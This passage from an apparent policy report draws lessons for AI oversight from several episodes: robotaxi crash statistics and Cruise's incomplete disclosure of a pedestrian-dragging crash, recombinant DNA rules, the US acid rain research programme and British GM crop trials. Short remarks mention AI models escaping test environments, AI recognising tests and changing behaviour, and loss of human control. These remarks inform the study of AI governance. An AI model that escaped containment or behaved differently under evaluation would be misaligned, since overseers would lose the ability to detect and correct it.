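Very little of this applies to other companies. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's vehicles and 10 involving those of Zoox, which Amazon owns, but could not calculate a crash rate for either without their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. Intersections account for 39% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but only 8% of Waymo's, which suggests that Waymo is particularly good at intersections. This method covers every company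 that files reports, but it cannot show whether a company is safe, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type as human drivers would have the same mix.

Companies with poor safety records have the least reason to publish their mileage. Others may withhold it for commercial reasons, so a company that doesn't publish its mileage isn't necessarily unsafe, but Waymo's results are a poor guide to the safety of such companies.

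### What Cruise left out

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On the night of 2 October, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

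Cruise showed DMV officials a video the next day but did not mention the dragging aloud. The department said the video ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging only later, from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole recording. A law firm hired by the company concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play it all, but that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the end.

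The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, and Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA had also left out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, for which it paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

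Disclosing the dragging would have changed the explanation of the crash but not the statistics, because Cruise had one serious injury crash either way. From the events up to the first stop, a reader could blame the human driver and think the Cruise car had done about as well as anyone could. But the dragging was a software mistake that any other car running the same software might have repeated. A regulated company may therefore find it fairly hard to hide that a crash happened, because an injury leads to police and hospital records, but much easier to hide why it was so bad.

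Regulators found out because more than one agency dealt with Cruise, and they could act because Cruise needed a permit to operate. The fines were trivial for a company of that size, but the suspension took its driverless cars off the road. Waymo's figures are also based on reports that Waymo files, though insurance claims provide a partial check because claimants have a strong incentive to report crashes.

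Most of these protections don't apply to the AI incidents that developers must report to California. If a model escapes from a company's test environment, there may be no injured person, police report or claim, and the developer may hold the only logs.

### Why the method worked for cars

Waymo's safety could be measured because road injuries are frequent enough to count, Waymo disclosed its mileage, and the police and the states had decades of records on how often human drivers crash. Sceptics and enthusiasts could argue about a correction factor while agreeing on what they were trying to measure. Most uses of AI have no such baseline. For example, an office that gives an AI agent access to its files rarely knows how often its human staff delete files by mistake.

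The software must also stay similar enough for miles driven on old versions to be evidence about the current one. Waymo pools miles from many releases because each release has too few on its own. That is reasonable if the releases improve gradually, but years of good driving could hide a bad update for a while. AI developers would have even less justification for pooling data across models, because their new models sometimes have quite different abilities from the old ones.

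Injury crashes are also a useful guide to deaths because the two usually begin in the same way, with a missed red light or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. They are not a useful guide to disasters that begin differently. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible new cause of crashes. If an attacker could make every car in a fleet accelerate at once, 271 million safe miles would be almost no evidence about the danger, because the calculation treats each mile as a separate trial and an attack would affect all the cars together. Many of the AI catastrophes that people disagree about would also begin differently from more common, less serious accidents.

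## Recombinant DNA research rules, 1974 to 1982

When biologists began to worry about recombinant DNA in the early 1970s, they had no record of accidents from which to estimate the risk. The technique, first reported in 1972, joins a gene from one species to DNA that a cell of another species, usually a bacterium, copies when it divides. Some biologists feared that an altered bacterium could escape from a laboratory and spread antibiotic resistance, toxins or cancer-causing viral genes. US officials restricted the research while this danger was still hypothetical, then removed most of the restrictions within about six years.

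### From a voluntary pause to federal rules

The dispute began in 1971, when Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. The viral DNA might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether the virus could cause cancer in people. Berg later chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on such risks.

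In July 1974 the committee's eleven members published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The members acknowledged that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a pause would delay worthwhile research. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines.

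About 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work should resume under safeguards that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended starting with strict protection and adjusting it as estimates of the risk changed. It also called for research on open questions, including how well laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory and whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them.

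Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in epidemics of gut infection, and William Smith presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass genes to other gut bacteria. Anderson also asked which members of one panel had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, and the panelists admitted they had too little experience. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for participants to take in the calculations about K-12. The final statement passed with only four or five votes against.

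NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the next day and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. Permanent guidelines followed in June 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes two kinds of protection that researchers had to combine.

Physical containment had four levels. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, P2 added safety cabinets for some procedures, and P3 required air to flow inwards throughout the laboratory. At P4, researchers worked through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets. Biological containment had three levels, EK1 to EK3, and relied on bacteria unlikely to survive an escape. EK1 used ordinary E. coli K-12. For the higher levels, researchers altered K-12 so that, for example, it died in sunlight or bile and needed nutrients that are scarce in nature. They also had to send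 data on its survival to NIH. The guidelines assigned a combination of levels to each type of experiment and banned some experiments altogether.

### The dispute in Cambridge

Critics objected to scientists writing their own rules. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that the biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw a conflict of interest in NIH regulating research it also funded. Time's 1977 article *DOOMSDAY* quotes a critic who compared the scientists to arsonists forming their own fire brigade.

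In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA when they were appointed. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed the next month.

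The board could choose acceptable precautions without settling how dangerous the research was, and people with no stake in the research could make that choice after hearing both sides. Congress was less successful. Its members introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate, so private companies remained free to ignore the guidelines.

### What the experiments found

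In June 1977, at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts agreed that the E. coli strain K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. K-12 came from a patient in the 1920s, and after decades in laboratories it could no longer colonise a healthy gut. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to colonise people, withstand their defences, harm them and spread. A typical experiment added at most one gene to the thousands K-12 already had, and was very unlikely to give it all those abilities.

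This was largely the same argument that participants at the Asilomar conference had passed over in 1975. It was more persuasive at Falmouth because specialists in infectious disease had time to examine it. But a harmless bacterium might still deliver a dangerous virus or pass its new DNA to hardier bacteria in the gut.

Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at NIH tested a worst case for the danger from viruses. They put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice and can cause tumours, into E. coli K-12. They gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection and checked the animals for infection. If bacteria carrying a whole virus could not infect such susceptible animals, bacteria carrying a random fragment of fruit-fly DNA would be even less likely to cause harm.

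The live bacteria did not infect the mice. Some purified DNA and some bacterial viruses carrying two joined copies of the polyoma DNA caused infections when the researchers injected them, but were far less infectious than polyoma itself. The team published its main results in two papers in March 1979 and a study of tumours in hamsters that September.

The same results supported opposite conclusions. Rowe, Martin and colleagues emphasised that cloning the virus in K-12 had made it many orders of magnitude less infectious. The biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon questioned in *Nature* that December whether the experiments had covered all the risks. Critics could point out that some of the injected material had caused infections and that one mouse virus might not represent every dangerous piece of DNA.

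A worst-case test was still more informative than the record of ordinary research. In the late 1970s, signatories of the 1974 letter drafted a statement that counted more than 250 investigations with no sign of harm. By the 3/*n* rule for clean test runs, this record made a rate above about one harmful project in 80 unlikely, but it did not rule out lower rates. It was also weak evidence about cancers that might take years to appear.

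### Who changed position

The microbiologist Roy Curtiss changed his position the most. In 1974 he responded to the call for a pause with a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter restrictions, and he stopped some of his own experiments. He later developed the weakened bacteria that the guidelines called for. By June 1977, according to the archive's description of a letter by Curtiss (1977), he considered experiments with K-12 harmless and wanted NIH to relax the rules for them.

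Several signatories of the 1974 letter also changed their minds. In October 1977 one of them wrote that evidence no longer supported the original fear that new organisms would spread widely, and opposed a bill in Congress. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, an organiser of the Asilomar meeting, was complaining that NIH was relaxing the guidelines too slowly. In 1980 and 1981 some of the other organisers supported proposals to abolish the advisory committee and make the rules voluntary.

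James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, changed his mind before any of this evidence appeared. At Asilomar he called for an end to the pause. In a Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory annual report (1976), he argued that nobody could effectively regulate work with known disease-causing organisms, so nobody could write logical rules for dangers that were even harder to measure.

Others remained worried. In December 1979 a member of the advisory committee objected to the broad exemption it had approved for K-12. He pointed to studies in which weakened strains had survived in people better than expected. He also complained that nobody had tested whether the strains could pass genes to anaerobic bacteria, which make up most gut bacteria, and that many questions raised at Falmouth were still unanswered.

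Some opponents had objections that no safety experiment could answer. At Asilomar, the activist group Science for the People circulated a letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and that the public had to take part. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in the group's magazine, also raised the concern that genetic engineering was becoming less far-fetched. People who feared how others would use the technique if it worked had little reason to be reassured when mice stayed healthy in safety experiments.

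### Evidence, commercial interest and habit

In *Molecular Politics*, the historian Susan Wright compares American and British policy and argues that the science alone cannot explain why both governments loosened their rules. The risks remained uncertain, while companies and elite researchers gained more reason to want fewer restrictions. By the end of the 1970s, bacteria were producing human insulin and growth hormone. Britain's advisory group included trade unionists representing laboratory workers, and British policy initially differed from American policy. After 1978 the two converged, as worries about international competition outweighed the unions' reservations.

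The dissenting committee member warned that each exemption encouraged scientists to attempt more kinds of work, which led to demands for further exemptions. The rules also began to favour researchers. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of European involvement, finds that the December 1978 guidelines suggested moving the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions.

The dates support the complaint that risk assessment came late. Berg's committee had asked for a programme of experiments in 1974, but NIH did not propose a full plan for one until April 1979, four months after the first major relaxation of the rules. The polyoma papers also appeared after that relaxation, so they could publicly justify it only in retrospect, although NIH officials may have known the results earlier.

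But commercial interest does not fully explain why the rules were relaxed. The 1978 revision loosened them most for experiments with K-12, the organism with the best safety evidence, and biologists such as Curtiss changed their views for stated scientific reasons. Safety data and commercial pressure arrived in the same years, so the order of events cannot show which had more influence. The decades without an accident that followed cannot show this either, because officials did not have that evidence when they decided. Fredrickson similarly argues that people should judge the Asilomar meeting by what its participants knew at the time.

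### How long it took

| Step | Date | Time since the 1974 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar meeting | February 1975 | 7 months |
| NIH guidelines | June 1976 | 1 year 11 months |
| Falmouth workshop | June 1977 | 2 years 11 months |
| First major relaxation | December 1978 | 4 years 5 months |
| First polyoma papers | March 1979 | 4 years 8 months |
| Much shorter list of restrictions | August 1982 | 8 years 1 month |

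The precautions caused some of the delay. Fredrickson, NIH's director from 1975 to 1981, wrote in a later memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Researchers needed P4 laboratories for experiments with tumour viruses, and few existed. Time reported in 1977 that two were nearly ready, including a sealed trailer where NIH planned to begin worst-case tests that summer.

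The 1976 guidelines also lacked a clear procedure for changing them. The advisory committee began drafting revisions in spring 1977, but NIH did not issue them until December 1978, after two rounds of proposals and a public hearing. Those revisions created a standard process. Anyone could propose a change, NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting, and the committee discussed it in public and voted. NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months. Having a standing committee therefore made revision faster only once there was a routine procedure for it. NIH also added members from outside science, which made it harder to dismiss the committee as researchers being lenient with themselves.

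LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the committee, estimates in the memoir's foreword that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed research by two or three years at most. He attributes much of the compliance to federal grants, which most of the research depended on. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried the technique on two patients without authorisation in 1980, NIH penalised him through his existing grants and limited his chances of new ones for three years.

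Scientists also had a strong reason to produce safety evidence, because convincing results could let them do cheaper and faster experiments. The same incentive could make them too quick to accept reassuring results. Open meetings and outside members partly checked this tendency, and publication gave critics the data they needed to object.

### Comparisons with AI

People have drawn different lessons for AI from this history. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites a case study by Katja Grace, which found that the debates over recombinant DNA and AI both concerned fairly novel risks that were complicated to reason about. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses Asilomar as evidence that a field can accept controls without giving up scientific progress. The history supports that claim, but the clean safety record does not show that the controls prevented a disaster, because the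 record would have been just as clean without them if K-12 had been harmless all along.

A pause would be harder to arrange in AI. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) describes recent calls for a slowdown as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. The biologists belonged to a fairly small field and largely depended on public money, whereas AI companies compete for customers and no single funder can make them all follow the same rules.

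Some historians doubt that Asilomar is a good model even for biology. Michigan Public (2025) quotes the historian Luis Campos calling it a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in many different ways. *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the meeting's fiftieth anniversary, argues that leaving scientists to govern themselves eventually bred public distrust, though *Science* may describe the meeting as responsible self-government. On that view, an AI industry that wrote and tested its own rules might keep its freedom for a while without persuading those who feared it.

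The biological evidence was also easier to obtain than evidence about AI, and it stayed valid for longer. Researchers could test a feared route to infection in a few cages of mice, and bacteria could not recognise a test and change their behaviour. K-12 was still the standard laboratory strain five years after Falmouth, so the findings still applied. Researchers can run similarly contained worst-case trials for some AI dangers, such as help with making a virus, but they would have to repeat them as models improved. The two sides have not agreed on an experiment that would count as the worst case for loss of human control.

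## Research commissioned to settle disputes: acid rain and genetically modified crops

The safety experiments on recombinant DNA came too late to shape the first rules. In two other disputes, over acid rain in the US and genetically modified (GM) crops in Britain, governments paid for research and expected to have the results before they decided. The American programme cost over half a billion dollars and had almost no influence on the law. The British trials addressed a much narrower question, and ministers followed the results for each crop.

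### Ten years of research on acid rain

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, mainly from coal-fired power stations and vehicles, turn into acids in the air. These acids can fall hundreds of miles from the source of the pollution. By the late 1970s scientists suspected that power stations in the Midwest were acidifying lakes in New York, New England and eastern Canada. In 1980 Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) and gave it ten years to study the causes and effects of acid rain and recommend what to do. GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987) reports that the program's annual spending grew from $17 million in 1982 to $86 million in 1987.

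By 1982 the acid rain dispute was already fairly specific, according to Riordan's *Acid Deposition*, an insider's account from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). American and Canadian scientists agreed that sulphur from the air had probably acidified several hundred lakes, but disagreed about how many others it had affected. The Canadians wanted to extrapolate from the lakes already studied. The Americans objected that researchers had mostly chosen known trouble spots, some close to smelters. The Canadians also wanted to limit the sulphate falling in rain to 20 kilograms per hectare a year, because they had found no acid lakes below that level. The Americans pointed to Scandinavian lakes that were acidic at 10 kilograms.

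Congress was divided too. Opponents of controls expected them to cost as much as $4 billion a year, and President Reagan and members from several coal-producing states wanted more research first. Supporters of controls set conditions for accepting research instead of action. Opponents had to show why each gap in knowledge mattered to policy, and the research had to be affordable, properly funded and likely to narrow the gaps within five to ten years. In 1983 and 1984 scientists worked with policymakers to design studies that met these conditions, including a statistical survey of lakes and streams to replace extrapolation from trouble spots.

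This request for evidence was more disciplined than most. But in Riordan's account the two sides agreed only on the questions, not on how many acid lakes would justify $4 billion a year, so they could accept the same survey and still disagree about the law.

### What the programme found

NAPAP published its first assessment in September 1987, two years late. In *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border*, Schindler (1992) criticises the assessment for counting lakes as damaged only if their pH was below 5. Biological damage begins below pH 6, where water is a tenth as acidic as at pH 5. Schindler's team had lowered the pH of an experimental lake from 6.5 to 5.05, making it about 28 times as acidic. The team's work indicated that such a change would eliminate about a third of the lake's species, but the lake was undamaged by NAPAP's standard. The programme's director, Lawrence Kulp, resigned,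 and a NAPAP representative later retracted the summary at a congressional hearing.

Under a new director, James Mahoney, NAPAP adopted the pH 6 threshold and opened its work to outside criticism. Its final report ran to more than 6,000 pages. According to Reason's *No Pap* (1990), 4% of the lakes sampled were acidic, industrial pollution had caused most of the acidification, and there was no evidence of harm to crops. Schindler's summary of the results attributes roughly half to three-quarters of the acidic lakes and streams in the East to acid rain. NAPAP also found damage to some forests, particularly red spruce at high elevations, and concluded that lakes would recover fairly quickly if sulphur emissions fell.

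Some of the best evidence came from a study that the electricity industry's research institute had started. Researchers identified fossil algae in dated layers of lake mud. Different species thrive at different levels of acidity, so the fossils record a lake's past pH. In the Adirondack mountains of New York, 40% of lakes originally had a pH below 6, and most of these became more acidic in the twentieth century. The timing of this acidification matched that of acid rain, not that of changes in land use.

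The coal industry and the EPA both welcomed the final draft. Bangor Daily News' *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster* quotes the president of the National Coal Association as saying there was "strong evidence that there is time" for cheaper measures. An EPA official said the findings clearly linked sulphur emissions to environmental damage. The two statements are compatible, since pollution can do real damage slowly. They still disagreed about how much to spend, and how soon.

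### Why the law did not wait

Both houses of Congress had passed clean-air bills by May 1990, and President George H. W. Bush signed the final law that November. It was designed to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by about 10 million tons a year. Levin (1992), who served on NAPAP's Oversight Review Board, confirms in *Orchestrating Environmental Research and Assessment* that the key bills passed before the programme issued its final reports. Russell, who chaired the board, judges in *NAPAP* that the programme had virtually no influence on the law. Russell blames poor assessment of what the findings meant, late and ineffective communication, and politicians who wanted a law more than a full account of the issues.

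Lateness cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the findings were public while Congress was debating. In early 1990, the Cato Institute published *Acid Rain*, an article in which Kulp used the research to argue against the pending bills, but Congress still passed one of them.

The programme had also neglected the economics of acid rain. In 1984 OTA, Congress's technology assessment office, could already forecast what controls would cost and who would pay, but not how much damage they would prevent. The law required NAPAP to study the economic effects of acid rain, but GAO found that the programme had cut back this work since 1985 because officials thought scientific research was more important. Legislators therefore learned a lot about lake chemistry but little about whether cleaner lakes were worth the cost of controls.

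Other critics objected to how the government ran the programme. Levin quotes the ecologist Gene Likens, who called it "'big' science on a forced march" and complained that nobody could reject poor reports the way a journal would. The oversight board conceded that science does not easily fit a political timetable. It recommended regular interim assessments, independent oversight, and treating assessment as the main task. Schindler blames political interference, and says officials used the slogan "not enough is known" both to obtain research money and to delay controls.

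The alleged tactic resembles the tobacco companies' "deny and delay" playbook, but it is hard to show that the research itself delayed the law. Reagan opposed major new controls, so Congress might not have enacted them in the 1980s even without a research programme to wait for, but Bush proposed amendments to the Clean Air Act himself. Riordan had observed that people demand more scientific certainty when they agree less about what to do, which fits the way politicians no longer needed the remaining answers once enough of them wanted a law.

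### How the data proved useful later

NAPAP's defenders point to its role after 1990. Peterson and Shriner (2004), in *Contributions of Acid Rain Research to the Forest Science-Policy Interface*, credit the lake survey with providing a baseline for judging whether the law worked. Later monitoring found a large, widespread fall in sulphur deposited by rain. Congress also kept the programme running to report on the law's results, and NAPAP (2011) concluded that the emission cuts required of power stations were not enough for the most sensitive areas to recover fully.

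Peterson and Shriner, who worked for the US Forest Service, also credit the programme with better forest monitoring and stricter quality control. Seventeen reviewers read its first major forest report, and the record of the writers' responses ran to 60 pages. These are real benefits, but not what Congress had paid for. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* goes further and treats the 1990 law as the programme's legacy. That is hard to reconcile with the order of events or Russell's verdict.

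The regional computer model, which simulated how pollution from each source would travel and fall, is harder to defend on these grounds. NAPAP finished developing it two years late, according to GAO's *Air Pollution* (1989), and Schindler thinks it added little to what a National Academy of Sciences committee had estimated in 1983.

### The British crop trials

The British dispute concerned crops genetically modified to survive weedkillers that destroy most other plants, so farmers could spray a whole field without harming the crop. Firbank, Heard and colleagues (2003) explain in *An introduction to the Farm‐Scale Evaluations of genetically modified herbicide‐tolerant crops* that several of these crops had cleared most of the regulatory hurdles. But in 1998 English Nature, the government's conservation adviser, raised the concern that fewer weeds might mean less food for farmland birds and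 other wildlife.

The government and SCIMAC, a group representing the agricultural industry, agreed that nobody would plant the crops commercially while trials took place. The trials, known as the Farm Scale Evaluations, began in 1999 with a pilot year. They tested whether growing these crops harmed farmland plants and animals more than conventional farming did. They did not cover whether GM food was safe to eat or whether Britain needed it.

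*On the rationale and interpretation of the Farm Scale Evaluations* (Squire, Brooks and colleagues, 2003) describes the design of the trials. Researchers studied beet, maize, and spring and winter oilseed rape at 60 to 70 sites per crop, or roughly 240 to 280 in all. At each site the farmer grew a GM variety in one half of a field and a conventional one in the other. The two halves had the same farmer and much the same soil and weather, so a consistent difference in weeds or insects across dozens of fields was probably due to the crop and the way farmers sprayed it. Researchers spread the plantings over three years from 2000 so that one unusual season could not decide the result.

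The results for the three spring-sown crops came out on 16 October 2003. ACRE, the government's statutory adviser on GM releases, gave its advice on 13 January 2004, and the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced the decision on 9 March.

| Crop | Wildlife in the GM half | Decision in March 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Beet | Less than in the conventional half | Oppose commercial growing anywhere in the EU with the spraying tested |
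| Spring oilseed rape | Less than in the conventional half | Same as for beet |
| Maize | More than in the conventional half | Agree in principle, with conditions |
| Winter oilseed rape | Results not ready until 2005 | None |

Beckett's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 2004) explicitly bases the decision on ACRE's advice about the trials. Commissioned evidence has rarely led so directly to a decision, in AI policy or elsewhere. The decision came less than five months after the trial results were published, following about five years of preparation and fieldwork.

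### The objection about maize

GM maize might have looked better for wildlife in the trials only because many farmers had sprayed the conventional maize with atrazine, a powerful weedkiller that the EU decided to ban shortly before the results appeared. According to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004), a parliamentary committee called the comparison invalid and wanted the crop retested before it was grown commercially.

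The environment minister, Elliot Morley, replied that he knew of no shortcomings in the maize trials. Scientists from the trials gave a better answer in *Nature* that March, when they separately reanalysed the fields where farmers had not used atrazine or similar chemicals. They concluded that the ban would reduce the GM crop's advantage but not remove it. The reanalysis relied on far fewer fields, so it was weaker evidence than a new trial would have been.

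The government's approval had little practical effect. Bayer, which owned the variety, pulled out (Liability Risk and Insurance, *Cautious OK to GM maize but company pulls out*), saying that the conditions made the maize uneconomic. By April, Scientists for Global Responsibility was welcoming the news that no GM crop was likely to reach British farms for several years (*Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK*, 2004). The group accepted the trials' findings on beet and oilseed rape, which counted against GM crops, and rejected the finding on maize, which favoured them.

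### Opponents with other objections

Many opponents had objections unrelated to weeds and insects, which even a perfectly designed wildlife trial could not have answered. One MP told Beckett in February 2004 that the public feared GM plants would contaminate conventional and organic crops. Another raised doubts about human health in March. Novotny (2004) reported in *Decision on Commercial Growing of GM Maize* that a national public debate and an opinion poll had both found more people against eating GM food than for it.

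Some campaigners also cited the trials as proof that GM crops in general damage the environment. The scientists had warned against this because they had studied one risk from one engineered trait in one farming system. A crop engineered to resist insects, for instance, might affect wildlife differently.

These are the views of committed opponents and do not show whether less committed people changed their minds. But they support a prediction, made in a paper written before the results (Organic Research Centre, 2020), that the trials would be more likely to inflame the dispute than to clarify it.

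### Sarewitz's argument that science can deepen a dispute

Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that such outcomes are normal. Research on a complicated subject produces so many valid facts that each side can assemble a respectable case from those that suit its values, which Sarewitz calls an "excess of objectivity". The problem arises even when the science is sound and quoted honestly, because someone has to decide which facts matter and cannot do so from the facts alone.

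Scientific training can reinforce the division. Geneticists who design a crop study its intended benefits, while ecologists study its unplanned effects on its surroundings. When a 2001 paper reported engineered genes in native Mexican maize, its harshest critics were mostly genetic engineers and its defenders mostly ecologists. The engineers focused on flaws in the laboratory method. One ecologist acknowledged those flaws but thought part of the paper still revealed something important about how genes spread.

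Sarewitz also argues that uncertainty tends to grow as the stakes rise and more institutions get involved. For over a decade, scientists working on a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada estimated that 0.1 to 1 millimetre of water a year seeped through the rock. Under pressure from outside reviewers, the government dug a tunnel and found traces of nuclear bomb tests 300 metres down, which meant that some water had reached that depth within 50 years. Outside experts then estimated the rate at 1 to 30 millimetres a year.

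Sarewitz argues that politicians should first bring the conflict of values into the open and settle it, then commission research to serve the goals they have chosen. His model is the 2000 US presidential election. Experts could have argued indefinitely about the true vote count in Florida, but courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most people accepted the result because they accepted the procedure.

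### Testing the argument

The acid rain programme fits much of Sarewitz's argument. The coal industry and the EPA took different facts from the same report, and a political change led to the law before the research was complete. The data became most useful after Congress had chosen a goal. Still, the research ruled out some claims on both sides, even though the political dispute continued. The study of fossil algae made it hard to deny that acid rain had acidified Adirondack lakes, and the crop research removed one of the environmentalists' arguments.

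The crop trials are a stronger counterexample. In 1999, a minister who wanted to protect wildlife did not know which crops would harm it, and examining people's values would not have answered that question. Sarewitz concedes that research can reduce uncertainty about a well-bounded problem, and the trials addressed one. But the wider dispute over GM food fits Sarewitz's account. In surveys from many European countries, most people said they would not buy GM food even if it were safe, better for the environment and cheaper. Trade rules let governments restrict such food only on scientific grounds, which gives people with other objections a reason to present them as worries about risk.

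Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan had already argued the opposite in *Acid precipitation and scientific fallout*, a defence of NAPAP in which he says that people who want to protect the environment have a duty to learn the costs and benefits of doing so. A voter cannot know from values alone whether halving sulphur emissions would save ten lakes or a thousand, and might reasonably support the law only if it would save a thousand.

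Sarewitz's examples also don't establish whether the research worsened the disputes or the disputes led to the research. Governments spend most on research where people already disagree, so expensive research and bitter arguments will occur together even if the research does no harm. Wider uncertainty is also sometimes an improvement. At Yucca Mountain, the narrow early range was probably wrong, and the tunnel exposed the error. The argument is most convincing as a warning about broad disputes in which people want different things. Anna and Ben's case is different because they could both want to avoid catastrophe and still disagree about what an alarm rate implied.

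### Scope, timing and prior agreement

| | Acid rain programme | Farm Scale Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Causes, effects and control of acid rain across the country | Effects of four crops on farmland wildlife |
| Time from launch to main results | About ten years | About five years |
| What happened meanwhile | Power stations kept operating under existing rules | Companies held back commercial planting |
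| Agreed beforehand | Which gaps in knowledge mattered | The comparison, and who would advise ministers |
| Not agreed beforehand | How much damage would justify controls | How much harm was too much, or what to do if farming practice changed |

The narrow scope of the British trials made a clear answer possible but excluded most of what the public was arguing about. NAPAP covered far more of the acid rain dispute, and its report was so large that each side could find support in it.

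The two programmes also differed in how delay affected the companies involved. Companies that opposed controls did not have to pay for them while NAPAP ran, so they lost nothing if the results were late. In Britain, the companies that wanted to sell seed had to wait for the results, which gave them a reason to cooperate and finish. Opponents of GM crops gained from the delay but could not easily prolong it, because the trials had a fixed number of seasons. The halt also ensured that the results would arrive before the decision.

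Neither government made a full if-then commitment. British ministers came closer, because they had announced that the results would go straight to ACRE and had defined harm by comparison with conventional farming. That was enough for beet and oilseed rape, where the comparison still held. For maize, the planners could have specified in advance how they would judge the crop if regulators banned the weedkiller used on the conventional half of each field. Trials of whether AI helps novices need a similar provision, because their baseline is internet search, which increasingly includes answers written by AI.
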